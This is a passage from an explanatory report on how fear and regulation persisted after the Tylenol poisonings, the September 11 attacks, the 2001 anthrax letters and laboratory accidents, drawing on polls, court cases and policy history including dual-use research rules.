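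Of the three measures of lasting concern, institutions therefore show by far the longest effect. The Chicago murders do not explain all of that effect. The agency tightened the rules in 1989 and 1998 after new poisonings, and might otherwise have left the 1982 version unchanged. But the first attack partly led to the later ones by showing how easily a murderer could poison people through products on shop shelves.

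### The company as a fellow victim

Time called Johnson & Johnson's response a model of crisis management, and the New York Times declared that it had "made a hero" of the company. The facts of the crime made it easy to sympathize with Johnson & Johnson. The FDA had cleared the factories, and Tylenol's packaging had met every requirement then in force. Rival products were open to the same attack, so people had no reason to think that a more careful company would have prevented the deaths. Johnson & Johnson also had no dealings with the poisoner, whereas the AI companies that people have blamed after shootings had supplied chatbots that the attackers used.

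The victims' families sued the company. In 1991 it settled the cases over the Chicago deaths for an undisclosed sum, but maintained that it could not have anticipated or prevented the crime.

People usually credit the recovery to the company's willingness to put safety before profit. This view has some support. Time reported that chairman James Burke ordered the national recall against the advice of government officials. People at the FDA feared the recall would add to the panic, and the FBI thought it would show extortionists how much power they had over a large corporation. But the FDA had been publicly advising people not to take Extra-Strength capsules since 30 September, five days before the national recall, so many of the 31 million bottles would have been very hard to sell anyway.

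The decision to bring the capsules back in November is harder to defend. Johnson & Johnson trusted in the new package, but one of its three layers was a carton with glued flaps, which the FDA later ruled did not count as tamper-resistant in a guide for inspectors, *CPG Sec. 450.500* (1992). Once it had caplets to replace the capsules, the company kept selling capsules for two more years, until Elsroth's death. In its defence, the 1982 rule allowed capsules, competitors sold them too, and the danger is clearer in hindsight.

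A prompt recall does not guarantee that sales will recover, either. Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994) list a company's reputation and outside influences such as media coverage, along with its response, as factors in the outcome of a crisis. They report that a crisis may barely affect a well-known company with a good image but devastate an unknown one. Procter & Gamble launched Encaprin, an aspirin capsule, nationwide in 1984 and recalled it in 1986 after a cyanide hoax. Nobody was poisoned, but sales never recovered. Procter & Gamble was as blameless as Johnson & Johnson, but its product had been on sale for only two years, and by 1986 customers had more reason to distrust capsules of any brand.

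### Drug disasters without an attacker

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

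Thalidomide, a West German sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy, caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide before its makers withdrew it in the early 1960s. Few of these babies were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had used the 1938 law to hold up approval and demand more evidence of safety. The 1962 amendments to the law required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's explicit approval.

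The laws that followed the attack changed how drugs are packaged, while those that followed the accidents changed how drugs reach the market. The accidents had the larger consequences, since every new drug must go through the approval system, whereas sealing a bottle adds little to its cost. Both sets of rules are still in force, so the accidents' effect on institutions has lasted at least as long as the attack's.

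But the contrast may have little to do with intent. Massengill's solvent was part of the product, and thalidomide itself was dangerous, so testing before sale could have revealed either problem. No factory test would have found cyanide added in a shop. Legislators and regulators chose remedies for the stage at which the harm entered. The scale of harm also differed. Seven people died in Chicago, while the elixir killed more than 100 and thalidomide injured thousands of babies.

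Both accidents fit Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, and the content of the laws that followed came from proposals reformers already had. A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and the elixir disaster gave it the support it needed to pass. The 1962 reforms grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices and marketing, which began in 1959. They required proof of effectiveness, which would not have kept thalidomide off the market because it worked well as a sedative. The FDA issued its 1982 packaging rule without a new law, relying on the authority over manufacturing practice that Congress had granted it in the 1962 amendments.

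Accidents have changed packaging too. Young children used to swallow aspirin and other household products by mistake, and in 1970 Congress passed a law that led to child-resistant caps. People now confuse this reform with the one that followed the Tylenol murders. The ABC News report on Betkouski, for example, says the murders led to child safety caps, but American medicine bottles had already had them for years.

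## The September 11 attacks and how long fear of terrorism lasted

More is known about how long fear lasted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than after the Tylenol murders, which left a long record of sales and regulations but little evidence of what people still feared ten or twenty years later. Nineteen members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. That night the polling company Gallup asked Americans how worried they were that they or someone in their family would become a victim of terrorism, and it was still asking the question in August 2026.

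### Twenty-five years of polls

On the night of the attacks, 58 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried about terrorism, according to Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026). The figure reached 59 per cent in early October and dropped to 35 per cent by late November. The decline then stopped, and in August 2026 the figure was 37 per cent, slightly higher than in late November 2001. In the full series from Gallup (2026), readings since 2001 range from 28 per cent in January 2004 to 51 per cent in December 2015.

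Gallup also asked, until 2017, whether further terrorism was likely in the United States over the next several weeks. The answers changed much more with the news:

| Poll | Recent events | Worried about becoming a victim | Further terrorism likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | September 11; start of the war in Afghanistan | 59% | 83% |
| September 2002 | First anniversary approaching | 38% | 60% |
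| June 2005 | No major attack in the West for over a year | 38% | 35% |
| July 2005 | London bombings | 47% | 57% |
| August 2011 | Death of bin Laden in May | 36% | 38% |
| December 2015 | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino | 51% | 67% |
| June 2017 | Attacks in Manchester and London | 42% | 60% |

Americans' answers changed less when poll questions did not ask about the next few weeks. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart compiled about 15 years of polls for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Just after September 11, more than 70 per cent of Americans thought an attack that would kill large numbers of people was likely "in the near future", and the figure was about the same in late 2013. In March 2002, 49 per cent worried a great deal about future attacks in the country. By 2025 that had fallen only to 40 per cent, according to the Washington Examiner's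 *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed* (2026).

In October 2001, 46 per cent of Americans called terrorism the country's top problem. By June 2009 only 1 per cent did, although 36 per cent still worried about becoming victims, according to Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low*. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) puts the share who considered it the top problem in August 2026 at less than 1 per cent.

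### Why worry outlasted attention

Part of the explanation is that the two questions measure different things. When pollsters ask for the most important problem, people weigh terrorism against everything else, so a recession or a war can displace it even if nobody feels safer. The question about worry names terrorism, covers the whole family, and lets people say they are "somewhat worried" about something they rarely think about. Fear did become milder, though, as the share who were very worried fell from 24 per cent in October 2001 to 11 per cent in 2026.

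Mueller and Stewart point out that the poll numbers rose and fell with events such as the London bombings, which would not happen if people were just saying what they thought pollsters expected. So people do not seem to give the same answer out of habit.

It is harder to say how much of the worry about terrorism is due to September 11. When Gallup first asked about it in April 1995, just after Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, 42 per cent were worried. The question that year mentioned an attack like the bombing. By April 2000 only 24 per cent were worried. The 2026 figure of 37 per cent is 13 points above the 2000 reading, the last before September 11, but five points below the 1995 one.

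Mueller and Stewart use the Oklahoma City bombing to explain why fear persisted after September 11. McVeigh also killed many people more or less at random, but he was an American with few accomplices, and police soon had him in custody. Islamist terrorism seemed to be part of a large, hidden foreign conspiracy. They compare the fear of Islamist terrorism with the fear of American communists during the Cold War. In 1954 about 40 per cent of the public saw domestic communists as a great danger, and in the mid-1970s 30 per cent still did, although the press had stopped writing about them.

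This fits the expectation that lasting concern depends on attribution. But bin Laden's death did little to reduce concern in the long run. The day after President Obama announced it, 62 per cent of Americans expected further terrorism, perhaps because they feared revenge. By August 2011 the figure was 38 per cent, almost the same as in November 2009.

An experiment by Weiss, John and colleagues (2016), in *Worth the risk?*, also casts doubt on whether arrests reduce fear. They asked 360 students in Spain and California to imagine that terrorists planned to shoot down airliners near their local airport. Some read that police had arrested the ringleaders and seized the missiles, while others read that the authorities had no leads and would close the airport. The two groups were about equally afraid. Because the students were reacting to an invented plot, the result is better evidence about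 first reactions than about fear that persists for years.

The foreign-conspiracy explanation also fits 2026 less well than 2001. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll finds Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign threats* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the largest threat to ordinary Americans' safety. In the poll, 42 per cent chose random violence such as mass shootings, 33 per cent chose domestic terrorism and 20 per cent chose foreign terrorism. People may be as worried as before but about different attackers, in which case some of the fear that seems to have lasted is new fear that replaced the old.

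News coverage probably helped sustain the worry. Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans’ Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism* cites a finding that terrorism accounted for nearly 36 per cent of the New York Times's stories about deaths in 2016, but less than 0.01 per cent of deaths in the United States. But coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because worry did not fall as coverage declined for much of the decade after 2001.

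### Stress, flying and driving

Severe distress faded much sooner than worry. Silver and colleagues (2002), in *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11*, surveyed 2,729 adults across the country within about three weeks of the attacks, and some of them again later. Two months after the attacks, 17 per cent of those outside New York City reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to them. After six months, 5.8 per cent did. A person has to be much more distressed to report such symptoms than to tell a pollster that they are somewhat worried.

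Behaviour also changed temporarily. Airline passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12 per cent fewer in December. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many people who avoided flying drove instead, which is more dangerous. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he found that traffic on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving, had been growing by about 1 per cent a year before the attacks, but was 5.2 per cent higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier. The increase shrank over the following months and disappeared after a year.

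Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes with the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000, and allowed for a slight rise in early 2001. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected from this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers on the four hijacked planes. He cautioned that this kind of study cannot rule out every other explanation.

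Su and colleagues raised the first of two main objections, which is summarised in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019). They argued that the overall growth of nearly 3 per cent in American driving in late 2001 was normal, because driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970. They found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also risen. They suggested that deaths rose because stress made people near the attacks drive worse, not because fear made people across the country drive more.

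Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, replied with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles over the previous year, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the five years before. Driving increased most in states with many highways or cars per person, and traffic deaths were more closely related to driving than to distance from New York, which is hard to explain by stress alone.

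*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raises the other objection, that the argument may commit the ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. Nobody knows whether the people who died on the road would otherwise have flown. State-level figures make the link more plausible but do not solve this problem. Fear of flying probably caused some extra road deaths, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain than its precision suggests.

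### Madrid, London and Paris

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spaniards travelled less by train for only two months, and road traffic fell instead of rising. Gigerenzer suggests several reasons for the milder reaction, including Spain's weaker car culture and its decades of experience with terrorist attacks.

The effect lasted longer in London. Four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus on 7 July 2005. Ayton and colleagues used data from earlier years to predict how many people would have travelled without the attacks. From that summer until the end of March 2006, Underground journeys were 7.1 per cent below the prediction, although full service had resumed by early August. Cycling was 10.6 per cent above its predicted level. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists were injured or killed than expected, but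 there was no detectable increase in car casualties.

Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2022), in *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, used monthly British polls of about 1,300 people to compare the London bombings with the 2007 attack on Glasgow airport and the 2013 murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London. The polls asked whether the risk of terrorism to British citizens was getting better or worse. All three attacks raised people's sense of risk by a similar amount in the first week. After Glasgow and the Rigby murder, that sense of risk returned to or near its earlier level within about a month. After the London bombings, it was still elevated up to 130 days later, when the observation period ended.

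The same study covers three failed plots to attack aircraft. These had a smaller effect in the first week, and it soon disappeared. Americans also became more worried at first after one of them, the 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Pew Research Center was conducting a poll when the news broke, and the share who were very worried about another attack rose from 17 to 25 per cent. So malicious intent is enough to alarm people, but the alarm lasts longer after many deaths and prolonged news coverage. This complicates the finding in Burns and Slovic's theme-park survey that casualties mattered little, because students answered that survey only once and it could not show how long their concern lasted.

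It is harder to measure how long fear lasted after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, in which gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people. In the United States, 49 per cent of people were already personally worried about terrorism in June 2015, when the Islamic State group was in the news, and the figure rose by only two points after the attacks. The share expecting further terrorism rose from 45 to 67 per cent, but the December poll also followed the shooting in San Bernardino, California, so the increase was not due to Paris alone. The French government declared a state of emergency on the night of the attacks and kept it in force for almost two years. By the time it ended on 1 November 2017, a new law had given the authorities several of the same powers outside a state of emergency.

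### Whether facts can reduce the fear

Mueller and Stewart conclude that policymakers can do little to reduce fear of terrorism. In *Putting Terror in Its Place*, Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022) tested whether accurate figures could reduce it. In May 2019 they gave 1,250 Americans a news story about a recent attack. One group read only the story. The others also read that the actual chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about one in 3.5 million a year, compared with one in 8,000 for car accidents. Some of these groups also learned that a Democratic politician, a Republican politician or a senior military officer endorsed the figures.

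Without an endorsement, the figures reduced the share of people who treated terrorism as an important priority for national security and foreign policy by 10 percentage points, about twice as much as with one. Silverman and colleagues describe the new level of fear as close to the level before September 11, and it had not risen again two weeks later. Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) likewise found that students who learned about terrorism came to see it as a smaller threat.

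These results suggest that people are easier to "unscare" than Alvin Weinberg thought. But two weeks is short compared with 25 years, and the experiment did not include a new attack, which might have undone the effect. Peace Science Digest notes that the researchers did not expect one exposure to the facts to cause lasting change without a shift in public debate. People may also have a reason to discount the figures, which describe past deaths, because part of what they fear is that terrorists will find a deadlier method.

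### The agencies that remained

Congress acted while alarm was near its peak. On 26 October 2001, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. On 19 November he signed the law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose federal employees replaced private screeners at airports. In 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which absorbed 22 agencies, including the TSA. September 11 had unusually large institutional effects for a focusing event, even excluding the biodefence programmes that grew after the anthrax letters.

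The TSA and DHS still exist in 2026, and most of the PATRIOT Act is permanent. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015 and let three surveillance powers expire in March 2020. At airports, some rules have become looser and others stricter. In July 2025 the TSA dropped the rule that passengers take off their shoes, which went back to Richard Reid's attempt in December 2001 to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes. In May 2025 the TSA began enforcing the identity-card standards of a 2005 law, which followed a recommendation of the September 11 commission.

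DHS's survival is weak evidence that Americans still fear terrorism, because the department has many other jobs. Its immigration officers drew far more attention in early 2026 than its counterterrorism work. The institutions have not made people feel safe. By Mueller and Stewart's count, the United States had increased domestic security spending by well over $1 trillion in total, yet the share of people worried about becoming victims of terrorism had hardly changed since late 2001.

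Although the government had failed to stop the hijackers, 88 per cent of Americans said days after the attacks that they had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that it would protect them from terrorism. By August 2026 the share had fallen to 55 per cent, but Gallup attributes much of the decline to partisanship. In 2021, under a Democratic president, 80 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans were confident. In 2026, under a Republican president, 29 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans were.

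### Terrorists or aeroplanes

After hijackers used airliners as weapons, people apparently avoided places where terrorists might strike, not just aircraft. In September 2001, 43 per cent of Americans told Gallup they were less willing to fly, and 26 per cent still said so in 2021. In 2021, 27 per cent were also less willing to go into skyscrapers, and 37 per cent were less willing to attend events with thousands of people. The pandemic may have affected the figure for events, but it had been 38 per cent in 2017.

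The new rules likewise focused on passengers, luggage and access to the cockpit. Airlines had to fit stronger cockpit doors, but Boeing 757s and 767s, the models the hijackers had flown, went back into service without any redesign of their engines or fuel systems.

Crashes whose cause is in doubt are a better test, because the explanation changes while the deaths and the aircraft stay the same. On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation alongside the safety inquiry.

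Before the cause of the crash was known, the government responded as if an attacker might have caused it. Eight days after the crash, President Bill Clinton announced stricter searches and asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on aviation safety and security. That autumn, Congress paid for more machines to detect explosives in luggage. The commission recommended a computer system for selecting passengers for closer checks.

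The FBI closed its investigation in November 1997 after finding no evidence of a crime. In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank, most likely because of a short circuit. Regulators' concern then shifted to the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued rules in 2001 to prevent sparks in fuel tanks, and in 2008 it required airlines to make tanks less flammable. The safety board had first urged action on flammable vapour in December 1996, so uncertainty about the cause only partly explains the delay. Refitting thousands of aircraft was also expensive.

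The security measures lasted longer than the suspicion that had prompted them. The computer system was still in use on 11 September 2001 and selected several of the hijackers, but this led only to extra handling of their checked luggage. Some people also continued to believe the missile theory, and in 2014 the safety board rejected a petition to reopen the case.

The crash had little visible effect on public worry about terrorism. In April 1996, 35 per cent of Americans were worried about becoming victims. Three days after the crash, when a bomb seemed quite possible, 39 per cent were. The difference is within the polls' margin of error, and Gallup had also changed the wording of the question.

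American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in the New York borough of Queens on 12 November 2001, two months after the hijackings, and killed 265 people. Officials closed the city's airports and several bridges and tunnels, but investigators said the same day that the early evidence pointed to an accident. In polls, fear of terrorism was already declining before the crash and kept declining after it. The share of respondents worried about becoming a victim fell from 39 per cent a week before the crash to 35 per cent two weeks after it, and the share expecting further terrorism fell from 74 per cent in early November to 62 per cent in mid-December. Mueller and Stewart suggest that the crash may have reinforced public alarm, because so many people first took it for terrorism. The polls do not support this, though the crash may have slowed the decline.

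The law that created the TSA came a week after the crash, but both houses of Congress had already passed versions of it. The crash killed more people than the Oklahoma City bombing, but the response to it was mainly technical. The safety board found in 2004 that the tail fin broke off because the co-pilot had moved the rudder too forcefully after the plane hit the wake of another aircraft. It also blamed the sensitivity of the rudder controls and the airline's training. American Airlines changed how it trained pilots, and in 2012 the FAA ordered changes to the Airbus models concerned.

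Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 with 150 people on board, flew into a mountain in the French Alps on 24 March 2015. It looked like an accident at first, but two days later a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane on purpose. The reinforced door that kept the captain out had been introduced because of the September 11 attacks. The crash was a deliberate attack but not terrorism, and attention turned to pilots' mental health and doctors' duty of confidentiality. Within days, European regulators recommended that two people always be in the cockpit, and in 2018 the European Union adopted rules on psychological assessments for pilots.

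## The 2001 anthrax letters and the oversight of life-science research

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people, two fewer than the Tylenol poisonings, but they changed who may work with dangerous microbes in the United States. Over the next 25 years, the government also began to control which experiments scientists may do, though only partly because of the letters.

The bacterium *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax, and its spores can survive for decades. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), someone in Princeton, New Jersey, posted letters containing spores to the New York Post and the television presenter Tom Brokaw a week after the September 11 attacks. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy followed three weeks later. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died on 5 October. Two postal workers in Washington, a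 hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died over the next seven weeks. Another 17 people fell ill, and 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. One contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

The letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so many officials and journalists suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. Within weeks, however, investigators identified the spores as the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, known as USAMRIID. This suggested that the spores came from a laboratory, but laboratories in several countries held the strain, so it did not show who had sent the letters. Secretary of State Colin Powell still mentioned the letters when he argued the case against Iraq at the United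 Nations in February 2003, though he did not say that Iraq had sent them.

### Fear faded before the FBI had a culprit

A Harvard survey in late October 2001 found that more than half of Americans had taken some precaution against bioterrorism, but only about one in 20 had obtained antibiotics. Burns and Slovic describe a sharp rise in concern, with people calling hotlines and taking suspicious mail to police and fire stations. Calls to health services and demand for antibiotics then fell, as officials explained that the threat was less serious than people imagined and that the postal service was screening mail. Gallup's measure of worry about terrorism fell sharply that autumn, in almost exactly the weeks when the five victims died. The letters may have slowed this decline, but they did not stop it.

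At that point the police had no culprit, as in the Tylenol case. The investigation lasted seven years and took more than 600,000 hours of work. In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth nearly $6 million.

The case against another scientist, Bruce Ivins, rested partly on genetics. Some of the spores grew into colonies that looked unusual because of mutations. Scientists working with the FBI developed tests for four of these mutations and used them on more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from different laboratories. Only eight samples had all four, and investigators traced them to a flask that Ivins, a microbiologist, kept at USAMRIID. The Department of Justice also pointed to his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing,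 and to a possible motive, since his life's work seemed likely to fail without some unexpected event. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI closed the case without a trial in February 2010, cleared other scientists and concluded that only Ivins could have committed the crime (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010).

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a review of the laboratory work in February 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI and the Justice Department published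 a response the same day, which is in the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents*. The FBI said its conclusion had always rested on the whole investigation, not just the science.

Public fear therefore faded years before officials named a culprit, and the doubts about Ivins did not bring it back. The lasting effects were institutional. The postal service went on irradiating mail to Congress, and Burns and Slovic noted in 2008 that the call for bioterrorism preparedness persisted.

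### Rules on people and materials

The first federal controls on dangerous microbes came after a 1995 incident in which nobody was hurt. Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which created a list of *select agents*, pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. Laboratories had to register before sending or receiving anything on the list, but they could store select agents without registering.

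The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed three weeks after Stevens died, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification such as research. It also barred certain people from handling select agents, including convicted felons, illegal drug users and most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 closed the gap in the 1996 rules. Every laboratory that possessed a select agent now had to register with the government, and the FBI had to check everyone with access.

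These rules probably would not have stopped Ivins, who worked at USAMRIID with official approval and continued there for years after the rules took effect. The government addressed the risk from insiders more directly after the FBI named him. In 2010 President Obama ordered extra protection for the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and laboratories that hold them must now assess whether their staff are suitable and reliable.

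USAMRIID, in effect the supplier of the anthrax, suspended most of its research in 2009 to check its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that its database did not list. Stevens's family sued the government for failing to secure the anthrax and settled for $2.5 million in 2011, without the government admitting fault.

Meanwhile, the government spent far more on the research itself. The biodefence budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, grew from tens of millions of dollars in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments. The increased spending paid for new high-security laboratories, which gave more people access to dangerous microbes. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned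 that no agency knew how many such laboratories there were.

### From materials to experiments

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed that experts review seven types of experiment before the work began. The committee drew on recent examples unrelated to the letters. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals, and published the result early in 2001. In 2002, American scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from pieces of DNA bought by mail order.

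The committee wanted scientists to mostly regulate themselves, with advice from a national board. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board could recommend that a journal withhold details of an experiment, but it had no power to stop the experiment or its publication.

The board's most difficult case came in late 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The board first asked journals to leave out key details, then supported publication of revised versions in March 2012. That month, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research, which required federal agencies to review projects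 that involved any of 15 agents and any of seven types of experiment. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes further rules issued in February 2013, a month after flu researchers ended a voluntary halt to the work.

### Why the response reached the laboratory

After the Tylenol murders, regulators changed the packaging rules and left the chemical industry alone. A poisoner could get cyanide from many ordinary businesses, but very few people outside research laboratories had virulent, purified anthrax spores. Legislators who wanted to cut off the supply of spores therefore had to regulate laboratories.

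This explains the rules on people and materials much better than the rules on experiments. The letters contained an ordinary laboratory strain that nobody had made more contagious or resistant to drugs, so even a complete ban on the experiments listed in the Fink report would not have prevented the attack.

Insider access explains even less of the early response, because Congress acted years before the FBI settled on Ivins as the culprit. The PATRIOT Act's restrictions on foreign citizens suggest that legislators were more worried about infiltrators than about trusted government scientists. The later checks on staff reliability do fit the insider explanation.

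The timing of the anthrax letters, soon after September 11, probably mattered most for the speed and funding of the response. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. They used bacteria from a commercial supplier and made 751 people ill, many times more than the anthrax letters did, but no federal controls on pathogens followed. The comparison is imperfect because nobody died and officials at first blamed food handlers. But Harris's order of plague bacteria harmed no one and still led to legislation, because Congress was already writing an antiterrorism law after the Oklahoma City bombing. In 2001, too, a large antiterrorism bill was already in progress. Burns and Slovic likewise attribute the "massive efforts" that followed five deaths to an attack "in the wake of September 11".

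### Laboratory accidents

The deadliest known anthrax accident killed many more people than the letters. In April 1979 spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Most people outside the area did not know what had happened, so the accident could do little to alert them to the risks of laboratories. The letters were widely reported because they went to news organisations and senators.

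Several laboratory safety lapses became public in the United States in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to other CDC laboratories, possibly exposing about 80 people. Government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health. The CDC also disclosed that it had sent out a sample of a harmless flu virus contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. Nobody fell ill in any of these incidents.

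In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for certain *gain-of-function research*, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Three laboratory lapses that made no one ill had thus contributed to a halt in experiments, although the murder of five people in 2001 had not. This fits the idea of signal value, because people learned from the lapses that even the country's leading laboratories could lose track of deadly microbes. But the paused experiments had not caused the lapses. Critics had been campaigning against such experiments since the H5N1 papers, and the lapses strengthened their case.

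The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby quantified that argument in 2014. They used records of high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory per year that a worker would catch the pathogen. Multiplying this by an assumed 5 to 60 per cent chance that such an infection would spread widely gave each laboratory about a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. At the lower probability, a pandemic that killed 2 million people would equate to an average of 200 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions, including staff vaccination, made the true risk far smaller, though both sides were extrapolating from very few infections.

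When the pause ended in December 2017, a new framework required extra review of such projects but did not prohibit them. The Verge (2017) reported that virologists considered altering a virus the only sure way to learn what its genes do. Lipsitch called the new review "a small step forward" but thought a proper review should reject experiments that create more dangerous viruses.

### A possible accident and the rules after COVID-19

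Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. Many of the first known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, which supports a natural origin. But researchers have not found an infected animal from the market, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, studied related bat viruses. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group said that most of the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that China had not provided the information needed to rule out a laboratory leak. Polls in early 2023 found that about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus probably came from a leak.

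The suspicion influenced policy although it had not been proved. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) described a proposal by the biosecurity board to extend reviews beyond research on highly lethal pathogens, since COVID-19 had done enormous damage with a low fatality rate. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) linked the policy that followed in May 2024 to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. SEJ's *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research* described the policy's aim as preventing accidents that could start a pandemic.

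The 2024 policy merged the earlier rules, as an NIH notice explained, and sorted research into two categories, dual-use research and work on pathogens with "enhanced pandemic potential". The second faced stricter review. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about risky projects.

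The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement took more than 14 months. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for research with any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Five of the outcomes cover the same ground as the Fink report:

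| Fink report (2004): experiments to review | July 2026 policy: outcomes that can rule out funding |
|---|---|
| Making a pathogen more virulent | Enhancing its harmful consequences |
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Resistance to drugs; evading detection | Resistance to treatment or prevention; evading detection |
| Easier transmission; use as a weapon | Greater stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
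| Changing which species it infects | Changing which species or tissues it infects |
| Not listed | Making a population more susceptible |
| Not listed | Creating or recreating an extinct agent |

The 2012 policy had already added the last two. The list has changed little in more than a decade, but the consequence of being on it has changed from a review to a possible ban. The newer policy also covers biological agents in general, whereas the 2012 version covered only 15.

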